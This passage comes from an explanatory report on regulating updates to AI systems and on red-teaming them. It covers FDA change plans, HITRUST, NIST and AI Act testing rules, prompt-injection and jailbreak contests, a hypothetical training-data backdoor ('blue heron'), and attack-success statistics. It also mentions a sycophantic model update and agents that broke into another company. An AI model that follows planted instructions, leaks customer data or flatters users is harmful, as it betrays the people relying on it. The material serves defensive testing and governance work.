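4. It retrains the model and compares it with both the version that the FDA authorised and the latest one on sale.
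5. If the model passes, the company updates the labelling, tells users what has changed, files the record and monitors the results.

The company could easily make a mistake at step 3. The hospital already has a written report for every X-ray, and taking labels from those reports would be much cheaper than paying three radiologists, but this would depart from the company's protocol. In one of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer of ventilator software had to use a different source of correct answers from the one in its plan, so it needed a new application even though the plan listed the change itself.

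Suppose the plan requires fewer false alarms, and 95% confidence that the share of collapsed lungs the software finds has not fallen by more than three percentage points. The company tests both versions on 600 X-rays that show a collapsed lung. The authorised version finds 540. The new version misses 14 of those but finds 11 that the authorised version missed, so it finds 537. The measured decline is 0.5 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a decline of 2.1 points to a gain of 1.1, so the new version meets the requirement on collapsed lungs found.

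With only 150 such X-rays, if the retrained model missed four that the previous version had found and found three that it had missed, the interval would run from a decline of 4.1 points to a gain of 2.8. The retrained model might be just as good, but the company couldn't show it, so it couldn't release the update under the plan. Manufacturers with little data will often be in this position, particularly for rare conditions.

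In the EU, the medical device rules govern this change until August 2028, when the AI Act's requirements become part of the same assessment. From then on, the company would have to check whether it had planned the retraining in the initial assessment. If it had not, retraining on new data would very probably affect compliance with the accuracy and data requirements, and the notified body would have to assess the system again.

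| Version of the change | FDA | AI Act, from August 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining is in the plan and the tests pass | No new application | Probably no new assessment |
| Retraining is not in any plan | New application | New assessment, if compliance is affected |
| Retraining is in the plan, but the labels come from old reports | New application | Probably a new assessment, because the company did not make the change it had planned |
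| The software also starts to flag pneumonia | New application | New assessment, because the purpose has changed |

If the company first sold this model in the EU before August 2028, it has had no assessment under the AI Act in which to plan changes. It is then unclear whether retraining counts as a significant change in design. The Commission also has until August 2027 to adopt rules that relax some of the Act's requirements where other laws, such as the medical device rules, already give equivalent protection. The Commission's rules can't remove the duty to reassess after a substantial modification, but they could reduce how many requirements a modification might affect.

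The hospital might prefer to retrain the model itself. If that amounted to a substantial modification, the hospital would become the provider and would need its own conformity assessment. From August 2028, the Act will require the original company to help by supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. Even with that help, few hospitals would want to become the provider.

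### Whether advance plans let bad updates through

The main objection to advance plans is that the regulator approves a method without seeing its results. The manufacturer collects the data, runs the tests and decides whether the model has passed, and it benefits commercially if the model passes. The FDA does not intend to review updates made under a plan when the manufacturer submits a later application. Unless an inspector asks for the records, it's possible that nobody outside the company will ever look at the tests an update passed.

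Supporters reply that waiting for approval also harms patients, because hospitals keep using a version with a known fault. The FDA aims to decide on the most common kind of application within 90 days, not counting the time the manufacturer takes to answer questions, and preparing an application takes even longer.

Which side is right depends on whether waiting for a new approval or skipping it would do more harm. Suppose a known fault causes the software to miss four extra collapsed lungs a month across all its customers, and a new approval would take five months. Waiting would lead to 20 missed cases. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance that the update has a flaw a reviewer would have caught, that the flaw would cause 20 missed cases a month, and that the company would notice within three months. Skipping the review would then lead to an expected 0.05 × 20 × 3, or three, missed cases.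 If the chance is 10% and the company takes a year to notice, the expected number rises to 24, and waiting becomes the better choice.

These numbers are invented, but the time a company takes to notice a bad update matters as much as the chance of making one. The FDA's guidance is weaker on detecting and reversing bad updates than on testing. The agency expects manufacturers to monitor their devices after an update, but only asks them to consider whether they will have criteria or a plan for returning devices to an earlier version. A regulator that accepts updates without reviewing them should require both monitoring and a rollback plan.

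Advance plans also suit some models better than others. The X-ray software does one thing, and a few hundred labelled images can show whether it still does that well. A general-purpose chatbot that gives medical advice could pass every test in its protocol and still be worse in a way nobody thought to test, as happened with OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o. A plan for such a product should probably cover only very narrow changes.

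Regulators could also borrow FedRAMP's approach and require manufacturers to send in test results within a few days of each update. This wouldn't delay any improvement, and it would let regulators spot manufacturers whose updates only just pass every time.

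## What frameworks require of penetration tests and red teaming

The tests described so far mostly measure whether a changed model still performs its task. Security frameworks also require companies to arrange authorized attacks on the model and the system around it. This work is called penetration testing, red teaming, adversarial testing or security assessment, and the same term may refer to different work in different frameworks.

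A penetration test of the system around the model looks for weaknesses in servers, accounts and connections. A security test of the model looks for ways to poison it, extract its contents or manipulate it through its inputs. Red teaming for harmful behaviour looks for things the model shouldn't do for anyone, including ordinary customers.

"Red teaming" is the least precise of these terms. AI companies use it for both attacks on a model's security and tests for harmful behaviour. In conventional security it means a simulated attack on a whole organisation, and NIST uses it this way in an extension to its penetration testing control, CA-8. A buyer who receives a supplier's "red team report" should therefore check whether the work included testing the model itself.

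### Three tests of one chatbot

Suppose the broadband company's assistant has five faults, and a different team carries out each test.

| Fault | Penetration test of the system | Security test of the model | Red teaming for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The page for editing the system prompt accepts a default password | Finds it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Customers who claim to be supervisors get the assistant to promise credits | Misses it | Finds it | May find it |
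| Someone planted 60 chats in the training data, and the phrase "blue heron" now earns a free year | Misses it | Probably finds it only with access to the data | Misses it |
| The assistant explains how to use router logs to see when an ex-partner is at home | Misses it | Misses it | Finds it |
| The account-lookup service returns any account the assistant asks for, and users can talk the assistant into asking for other people's | Finds half | Finds half | Misses it |

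The router answer doesn't break any security rule, because the customer is asking about his own equipment. The planted phrase is a backdoor, and a tester who can only use the chat window has almost no chance of guessing it.

The last fault is the most dangerous, and two competent teams could both underrate it. The penetration testers find that the lookup service doesn't check who is asking, but they rate the problem as minor because only the assistant's own servers can reach the service. The model testers get the assistant to request a stranger's account, but they work on a copy with a dummy lookup service and assume the real one would refuse. Someone has to test the whole path from the chat window to the customer database.

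### What the certification schemes require

HITRUST requirement 07.06hAISecOrganizational.1, which is part of every HITRUST AI security assessment, requires organisations to carry out security assessments that consider AI-specific threats, such as poisoning and model inversion (reconstructing training data from a model's responses). They must do this before deploying a new model, before deploying new or significantly modified infrastructure, and at least once a year after that. They must then treat the risks they find, adding countermeasures where necessary.

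HITRUST's requirement lists red teaming and penetration testing only as examples, so a company could probably do one and skip the other. It doesn't specify who should do the testing or mention harmful behaviour. It refers to "new models" but not to changed ones. Version 3.3 of the broadband company's assistant kept the same base model, so the company could argue that no new model existed and that last year's security assessment still counted. Under HITRUST's separate change requirement, the company would still have to test the new version, but not necessarily by attacking it. This gap is significant because fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals.

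The Cloud Security Alliance's control TVM-07 requires "periodic" penetration tests by independent third parties but sets no interval, and the auditing guidelines for model providers add tests for model inversion, extraction and evasion. Under AIS-09 and AIS-10, auditors check that the provider regularly red-teams how the model handles inputs and outputs, including attacks in other languages and attacks that use images or sound. TVM-03 requires the provider to look for vulnerabilities in its systems at least monthly. Only TVM-07 requires outside testers, so a provider could hire a firm to attack its servers and have its own staff red-team the model.

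The alliance is stricter than HITRUST about what happens after a test. Its auditors check that the provider retests a model after fixing it, using attacks where appropriate. Retesting matters because a fix for one jailbreak often blocks little beyond the exact wording the tester used.

SOC 2 does not require penetration testing. Under criterion CC4.1, a company must evaluate whether its controls are present and working, and the notes to the criterion list penetration tests as one way to do this, alongside certifications and internal audits. An auditor can issue a favourable report without a penetration test, though many buyers expect one.

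Of the schemes here, AIUC-1 calls for the most frequent testing. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that works on insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025. The standard calls for outside experts to test an agent at least every three months for resistance to attack, and also for harmful outputs, invented answers and unsafe use of tools. It also comes closest to requiring both tests of the model.

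### NIST, ETSI and the EU

NIST's control CA-8 requires an organisation to carry out penetration tests on the systems it chooses, as often as it chooses. SP 800-53B sets baselines of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, and includes CA-8 only in the high baseline. RA-5, on vulnerability scanning, is in all three baselines, while SA-11(5), which requires a system's developer to carry out penetration tests, is in none.

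NIST's planned AI overlays build on its moderate baseline, which requires vulnerability scanning but not penetration testing. Scanners compare software with lists of known flaws, so they can detect an outdated machine-learning library but not a chatbot that trusts anyone who claims to be a supervisor. The January 2026 outline for predictive AI therefore proposes adding two penetration-testing controls, CA-8 and SA-11(5). Its provisional list omits CA-8(1), which requires independent testers, although NIST says the list is incomplete.

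Under ETSI's standard, developers test models and systems before release, and operators test them again before deployment with the developers' help. Both should use independent testers with relevant skills, and developers should pass on what they find. ETSI also asks developers to treat a major update as a new version and test its security again. This closes the gap in HITRUST's wording, at least for updates the developer considers major.

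Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts to exploit their weaknesses, including data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial inputs and attacks on confidentiality. It doesn't mention penetration tests. Article 9 requires providers to test these systems before sale, against measures and thresholds set beforehand. A provider could meet both articles with a good penetration test and a good attack on the model, but it has to decide for itself what counts as good.

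Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies only to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Their providers must carry out and document adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks. This is closer to red teaming for harm than to a security test, because the main worry is what the model might help someone do. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary July 2025 code of practice also promise to use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one they have already shown to be safe or they look for a qualified evaluator and can't find one.

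| Framework | Testing interval | Independent testers | New test after a model change |
|---|---|---|---|
| HITRUST | At least yearly | Not specified | For new models. New versions not mentioned |
| Cloud Security Alliance | "Periodic" penetration tests, monthly vulnerability detection | Required for penetration tests | Under the provider's own criteria for new versions |
| NIST CA-8 | The organisation decides | Only with extension CA-8(1) | Not specified |
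| ETSI | Before release and before deployment | Recommended | After major updates |
| SOC 2 | None | Not specified | Not specified |
| AIUC-1 | At least every three months | Required | Within three months at most |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Before sale | Not required for testing | After a substantial modification |
| AI Act, systemic-risk models, with the code | No fixed interval for full tests | Promised in the code, with exceptions | At trigger points the provider sets |

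### Staff testers and hired firms

A company's own testers know the system well, can read its prompts and logs, and are available every week. But they usually work for the people who want to release the product. A company can reduce this conflict by having testers report to someone outside the product team who has the power to stop a release. OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o even though its expert testers felt that something was off about it.

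Hired firms bring an outside view and experience from other clients, but they depend on the client. The client chooses the firm, pays it, sets the scope and the number of days, and can hire a more lenient firm next year. If the broadband company leaves the account-lookup service out of scope because it is "internal", even an excellent firm will miss the worst fault and still write an accurate report. Readers can judge such a report better from a list of exclusions, with a reason for each, than from the firm's reputation.

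Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets stricter criteria for evaluators of the most advanced models. They should have expertise in how such evaluations go wrong, hold no equity in the company, and not depend on it financially or operationally. Few commercial testing firms could meet the last condition for their biggest clients.

### Government testing under Executive Order 14409

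Government agencies seem well placed to test AI models independently because they don't depend on AI companies' fees. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, requires agencies to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' capabilities in cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence.

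The White House finished the framework by its August deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*) but did not publish it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to release results or disclose who took part, though OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted its Astra model. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) was still asking in mid-October which models the framework covers, and calls it a "de facto" licensing system. That description has some basis, as De Mooy counts a two-week restricted rollout of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 among the events of the framework's first two months. De Mooy sees no legal basis for the process beyond government pressure.

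The NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody outside the government is in a position to catch errors. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors, because their contracts restrict outside work and so they don't depend on developers' fees. Hickok's *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026) points out that the executive order doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress.

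Defenders of secrecy have a fair point, because a published benchmark would show adversaries which attacks the government can detect. De Mooy suggests a compromise modeled on export controls, where officials long published the thresholds, such as encryption key length, but kept their methods classified.

For a company that buys AI, though, the more basic problem is that these tests estimate how well a model can attack other systems, not how well it resists attack. A model could score poorly on such a benchmark, and so escape review, yet still disclose customer records in response to a cleverly worded prompt. Even a published result would be weak evidence that any of the requirements in the table had been met.

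### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, the two companies began letting outside evaluators work on their premises. Both had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six firms signed this voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord commits them to an independent external auditor or evaluator, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it names no common auditor or testing method. Each company has been able to choose its evaluators and negotiate the terms.

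Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question without revealing the redacted contents.

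Anthropic plans to give evaluators three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR is at the highest level. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is at the lowest and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Their terms vary a lot. Transluce has six weeks on site to review OpenAI's alignment evaluations (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Under the terms quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo has a team of six for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact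 confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but may not request redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

Goodfire's researchers will help monitor and debug training runs, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that their "primary audience" is OpenAI's own staff. That makes Goodfire more of a consultant than an auditor, though it will also publish its findings.

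Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, and many researchers think OpenAI fell short of it. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that the company in many cases approves each member of the assessors' teams and chooses which staff they can speak to. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would discourage most people with something awkward to report. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors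 can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Time may limit assessors as much as access does. Three outside researchers investigated OpenAI after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, and they had six days on site in total. Mother Jones reports that the volume of material led them to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output often missed key details or was wrong. Security specialists disagree about whether Anthropic's arrangement is better. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", while John Strand of Black Hills Information Security calls the arrangement the best news he has seen all week. Both are probably right. Six people can find serious problems in the areas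 they reach, and METR's right to publish means that outsiders should hear about them. But a lack of reported problems in other areas is very weak evidence that none exist there.

Embedded evaluators also don't replace a deployer's own tests, because they examine whether a provider's models might deceive their developers or help someone build a weapon. A hospital that connects one of these models to its patient records still needs testers to attack its own prompt, tools and servers.

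### Yearly tests and monthly changes

A yearly test suits a system that changes slowly. If the broadband company tests its assistant each January and changes it every month, by December its latest report describes a version that is 11 changes out of date. On average, the latest yearly test is six months old and the latest quarterly test is about six weeks old.

The obvious reply is to let changes trigger tests. The EU code of practice takes this approach for lighter evaluations, at points that the provider defines by time, training stage or computing power, for example. But a full manual test before every release is impractical. If testers need two weeks and the company releases monthly, each version would spend half a cycle waiting. The broadband company could instead match the test to the change:

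| Trigger | Test |
|---|---|
| Edit to the system prompt or a filter setting | Automated attacks |
| Fine-tuning or a new base model | Automated attacks, then manual tests of security and harmful behaviour |
| New tool or data source | Manual attack on the whole path, from the chat window to the data |
| New hosting platform | Penetration test of the system |
| 12 months without a full test | All three kinds |

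The last row is there because attackers learn new methods even when the model stays the same. The Amazon researchers' report on bypassing Claude Fable 5's safeguards reached the US government within days of the model's wide release. Testing only after changes would miss a technique published the following week. Suppliers can also change a model without telling the deployer, so the automated attacks should also run on a schedule.

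Unlike scheduled tests, tests triggered by changes depend on someone deciding which row each change belongs in. Engineers under pressure will tend to call a change minor, and a one-line edit to a prompt looks minor even when it isn't. The company can limit this by having the security lead classify each change and by recording the reason whenever a change triggers no manual test. Under HITRUST, it should also state in its policy that a fine-tuned version counts as a new model.

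## How a model is tested, and what the result can show

The staff or hired firm testing the broadband company's assistant must make several decisions before the first attack, and these largely determine what the result can show.

### Permission, scope and threat model

Attacking a computer system without permission is a crime in most countries, so testers first get a signed letter from someone entitled to give permission. The letter names the systems, the dates and a person to call if something breaks. The broadband company can authorise attacks on its own servers, prompts and tools, but not on anyone else's. If it rented its model from a supplier, it would also need to check the supplier's terms, which often forbid attempts to get round safeguards.

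The scope lists what the testers may attack and what they must leave alone. It should also specify which accounts they may use, so that a test doesn't disclose a real customer's address, and what they should do with any personal data they find.

A threat model describes who the attacker is, what they want, and what they can see and control. The assistant needs at least two. In one, a customer uses the chat window to try to get a stranger's account details. In another, an attacker who never uses the chat window plants instructions in a document that the assistant will read.

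Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, set out the threat model for a public contest. Contestants controlled one fixed piece of outside content, such as an email, a web page or a file, that an agent would read while working. They could see the conversation up to that point and knew which action they had to provoke. Real attackers usually know less, so the researchers treat their results as an upper limit for attacks that get only one turn. The contest did not cover attackers who try again in the same conversation.

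The company also has to choose how much information and access to give the testers. A tester with only the interface sends messages and reads the answers, as a customer would. A tester with the weights can calculate how each change to an input affects the output, or fine-tune the model to stop refusing requests. Useful options in between include giving testers the system prompt and logs, or a copy with the safety filters switched off. Interface-only tests are realistic, but testers spend much of their time learning things that a patient attacker would learn eventually.

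Anyone can download the open-weight model behind the broadband company's assistant and practise attacks on it, so the company's testers should have the weights too. Davies (2025), a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, estimates in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

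### Running the attempts

Software can try thousands of variations of an attack, which people do less well, but people are better at inventing attacks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), written for the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, compared the two approaches. The team collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources. Software combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and one experienced red-teamer assembled another 500. The team then used the attacks to ask leading models for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, explosives, or cyberattacks.

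An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one of these fields. Against Grok 4.5, 63 of the random attacks (6%) and 385 of the expert's (77%) met that standard. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 (2%) and 231 (46%) did. The expert's attacks did best in the same fields as the random ones, so experience mostly improved attacks on weak points that software could already find. A company with a small budget could therefore use software to find the weak areas and pay people to work on those.

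Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the team used three stages:

1. It tried each attack on eight requests per field and kept those that worked on at least four.
2. It tried the survivors on 24 new requests per field, again keeping those that worked on at least half.
3. It tried the remaining attacks on all 72 requests and applied the 75% standard.

An attack with a true success rate of 75% would pass the first stage about 97% of the time, so the shortcut discards few strong attacks.

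### Judging success

The testers should write down what counts as success before they begin. For the assistant, the rule might be that an attack succeeds if a reply contains any detail of another customer's account that the tester did not supply. A looser rule, such as "the assistant behaves inappropriately", lets the testers or the client decide afterwards which results they want to count.

Large tests can produce hundreds of thousands of replies, too many for people to read, so they use language models as judges. Timm and colleagues used a judge that scored each reply on whether it complied, whether it was relevant, and how many harmful details from a prepared list it contained. A reply counted as a successful attack only if it passed all three thresholds. The judge agreed with human labels on 89% of 600 replies. It wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6%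 of the real successes.

The effect of these errors depends on how often attacks succeed. A judge with these error rates would report a success rate of about 32% if the true rate were 40%, and about 2.7% if it were 0.5%. In the second case, most of the replies it flagged would be false alarms. A company with a 1% limit should therefore have a person read every apparent success and a sample of the apparent failures.

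The rule for counting an attack as successful can change the result just as much. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran, most scenarios required the agent to take a harmful action and hide it from the user in its final answer. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the action in about 16% of attempts but hid it in only about half of those, so the official attack success rate was 8.5%. A company that mainly wants to know whether money would leave an account should use the higher figure.

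### Severity, repair, retest and report

In an ordinary penetration test, the testers rate each weakness by how easy it is to exploit and how much damage it could do. Rating a model's weaknesses is harder because the same attack may work once and fail the next time. The rating has to take account of the success rate but can't depend on it alone. These invented findings are for the broadband company's assistant.

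| Finding | Successes | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| It requests a stranger's account from the lookup service and receives it | 2 of 300 | Critical |
| It explains how to use router logs to track an ex-partner | 18 of 20 | High |
| It promises credits to customers who claim to be supervisors | 24 of 60 | Medium |

The first finding has by far the lowest success rate, but it is rated highest because a script can make 300 attempts in an hour and each success exposes somebody's personal data.

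A company can repair the model or the system around it. To fix the first fault, engineers can make the lookup service check the customer's login and return only that customer's records, however an attacker words the request. Adding a line to the system prompt about people who claim to be supervisors is quicker, but only makes the trick less likely to work. Letting the assistant offer only credits that the billing system has already approved would be safer.

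The testers then repeat the attack and try new versions of it, preferably written by someone who hasn't seen the repair. Suppose the supervisor trick now fails in all 60 attempts with the original wording but succeeds in 9 of 60 with new wording. A company that reran only the original attack would have wrongly closed the finding. A repair also changes the product, so it has to go through the release gate like any other change.

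The final report should identify the exact version tested, with its hashes. It should give the threat model, the exclusions, the testers' level of access, the number of attempts of each type, the rule for success and the judge's error rates, followed by the findings, repairs and retest results. Working attacks should go in a separate document with restricted access. Timm and colleagues sent AI companies an unredacted version of their report before publishing one that left out operational details.

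### What an attack success rate measures

The attack success rate is the share of test attacks that achieve their stated goal, so it depends on what the testers count as an attack. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran, contestants made 271,588 attempts and submitted 67,634 of them for judging. Judges found 8,648 successes, which is 3.2% of the attempts or 12.8% of the submissions. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate in the contest, at 0.5% of attempts, but at least one attack succeeded against it in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted.

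A low rate per attempt also gives little protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, it has a 99% chance of failure, and the chance that 100 independent attempts all fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%. The attacker therefore has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
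|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 8.5% | 59% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Real attempts aren't independent. Someone who sends the same message 100 times may fail every time if the model's answers barely vary, while someone who learns from each refusal may need far fewer attempts. In the contest, successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that contestants were running out of weaknesses to find.

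A test in which every attempt fails doesn't prove that the success rate is zero. If the true rate were 1%, 300 attempts would all fail only about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.049. After 300 failures in 300 attempts, testers can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%. For any test with no successes, dividing three by the number of attempts gives approximately this 95% upper limit.

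By the same reasoning, the broadband company was too lenient in passing version 3.3 after 2 leaks in 300 attempts. The true rate could easily have been about 2%, twice the company's limit. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was below 1%, the company would have needed about 630 attempts with no more than two leaks.

Such limits apply only to the kinds of attack that the testers tried, in the mixture they chose. If all 300 attempts were typed in English, the result gives no assurance about Spanish messages or uploaded photographs. Making 30,000 attempts of the same sort would narrow the range, but the result would still not cover Spanish messages or photographs.

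For a well-defended model, the effort an attacker needs is often more informative than the attack success rate. UK AISI measures the time its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI estimates the cost of finding one, which averaged about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro with random search. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of the work, reports no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. These estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend.

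### Results of large tests

The security company Gray Swan AI ran a public contest in March and April 2025 with the support of UK AISI and several AI companies. Contestants tried to make AI agents equipped with simulated tools misbehave, for example by leaking private data or taking forbidden actions. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), instructions hidden in outside data succeeded 27.1% of the time on average, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. Gray Swan's later contest, which Dziemian and colleagues describe, focused on hidden instructions.

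UK AISI works with small teams of experts instead of crowds. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert broke the first system's safeguards against biological misuse in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness, while breaking the second system's took more than seven hours and a new attack.

| Test | Method | Models | Result |
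|---|---|---|---|
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | 1.8 million attempts by almost 2,000 people in 44 scenarios | 22 | Over 62,000 successes, and every model failed in every scenario type |
| Dziemian and colleagues | 271,588 attempts by 464 people in 41 scenarios | 13 | Success rates from 0.5% to 8.5% |
| UK AISI | Experts timed while they looked for universal jailbreaks | Not named | Found one in every system tested |
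| Timm and colleagues | 1,500 prepared attacks, with up to 72 requests in each of five fields | 7 | Universal jailbreaks in three models, none in four |

The first contest also produced a collection of successful attacks, which the organisers ran again on 19 models. One attack per scenario broke 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model, and ten broke nearly all of them on most models. Each attack had already worked on at least one model, so these figures apply to an attacker with a good collection, not a beginner.

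UK AISI broke every system it tested, whereas FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for four models. Defences may well have improved between December 2025 and July 2026, but Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, because running them at this scale would have cost too much. These include Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that UK AISI published in February 2026 and that works against the best-defended systems. The four models passed a test of resistance to prepared attacks, but a determined attacker would also try adaptive ones.

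### Changes between model generations

Newer models often resist attacks better, but the headline figures can overstate the improvement. When Dziemian and colleagues ran 2,679 successful attacks from their contest on other models, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Part of that difference arose because contestants had developed some of the attacks against Gemini 2.5 Pro and none against Gemini 3 Pro.

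A new version of a model can also improve in one field but not in others. The FAR.AI expert found 10 universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, the expert found about as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3, or more. A buyer who read only the biology result would have thought the new version was much safer.

Tests sometimes show that a model has become less resistant to jailbreaks. According to thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported in its November 2026 system card that both new models' resistance had declined and that it had adjusted how the models handle high-risk requests. A system card is the document a developer publishes about a model's capabilities and safety tests.

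A more capable model is not reliably more secure. UK AISI compared models' scores on a hard science exam with their resistance to attack, and capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. It attributes most of the difference between models to how much effort companies put into their defences. Dziemian and colleagues found a weak link in the same direction, too small to distinguish from chance with 13 models. A new model's higher scores on other tests are therefore not a good reason for a deployer to skip security testing.

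Attacks that beat strong models are especially useful to testers. The 44 attacks in the collection that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. A test that uses only attacks on weak models can therefore make a strong model look almost completely secure.

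### Repairs that cover only known attacks

Developers tend to fix the attacks they know about. Timm and colleagues rewrote public jailbreaks instead of copying them, because they expected that companies had blocked the exact wording but that the underlying method still worked. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that stronger attacks, adapted to each defence, got past published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Dziemian and colleagues point out that adaptive attacks have since beaten some defences whose originally reported attack success rate was 0%.

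A company can withhold some attacks from its engineers to test whether their repairs work against attacks they haven't seen. Suppose the testers find five families of attack, each of which works about 30% of the time. The engineers see examples of four and repair the model. If the success rate falls to zero for those four but only to 25% for the fifth, the repair does little more than block the families the engineers saw.

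The company can also update its defences as new attacks appear. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a safety filter in live use that is updated in this way. Other software monitors the filter's traffic for new types of jailbreak and harmful request, and each confirmed case triggers an update to the filter. This shortens the time for which an attack works, but does not prevent harm before the update.

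### NIST's mathematical argument

In June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof that supports continuous testing and updating. NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev, lead author of the agency's attack taxonomy, had published the work in an engineering magazine the month before. According to NIST, the proof implies that there will always be some way to prompt an AI system to disregard its rules.

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts a 1974 version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. The argument assumes that everything an AI system does is computation, and that a "checker" accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof that the checker can verify. In the main version, prompts can be of any length. The set of prompts that a policy blocks is then infinite, because anyone can lengthen a blocked prompt by adding harmless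 text. The proof goes as follows:

1. Choose a number *n*, and consider this statement about a blocked prompt: "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than *n* bits".
2. Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. There are infinitely many blocked prompts, so the statement must be true of infinitely many of them.
3. Write a program that goes through all the blocked prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts the statement for some prompt, and then outputs that prompt.
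4. This program is short. Apart from a fixed part, it only has to contain the number *n*, and writing down even a million takes about 20 bits.
5. If the checker ever accepted the statement, a short program would output a prompt that supposedly needs a long one. This is a contradiction, so the checker never accepts the statement, although it is true of infinitely many prompts.

The proof therefore shows that there are true facts about prompts that a given checker can't verify. Those facts concern the length of the shortest program that can produce a prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful, and a filter can block a prompt without knowing that length. The theorem doesn't establish Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will get past any policy. The prompts in the proof are by definition ones that the policy blocks, and the search in step 3 requires a way to list them.

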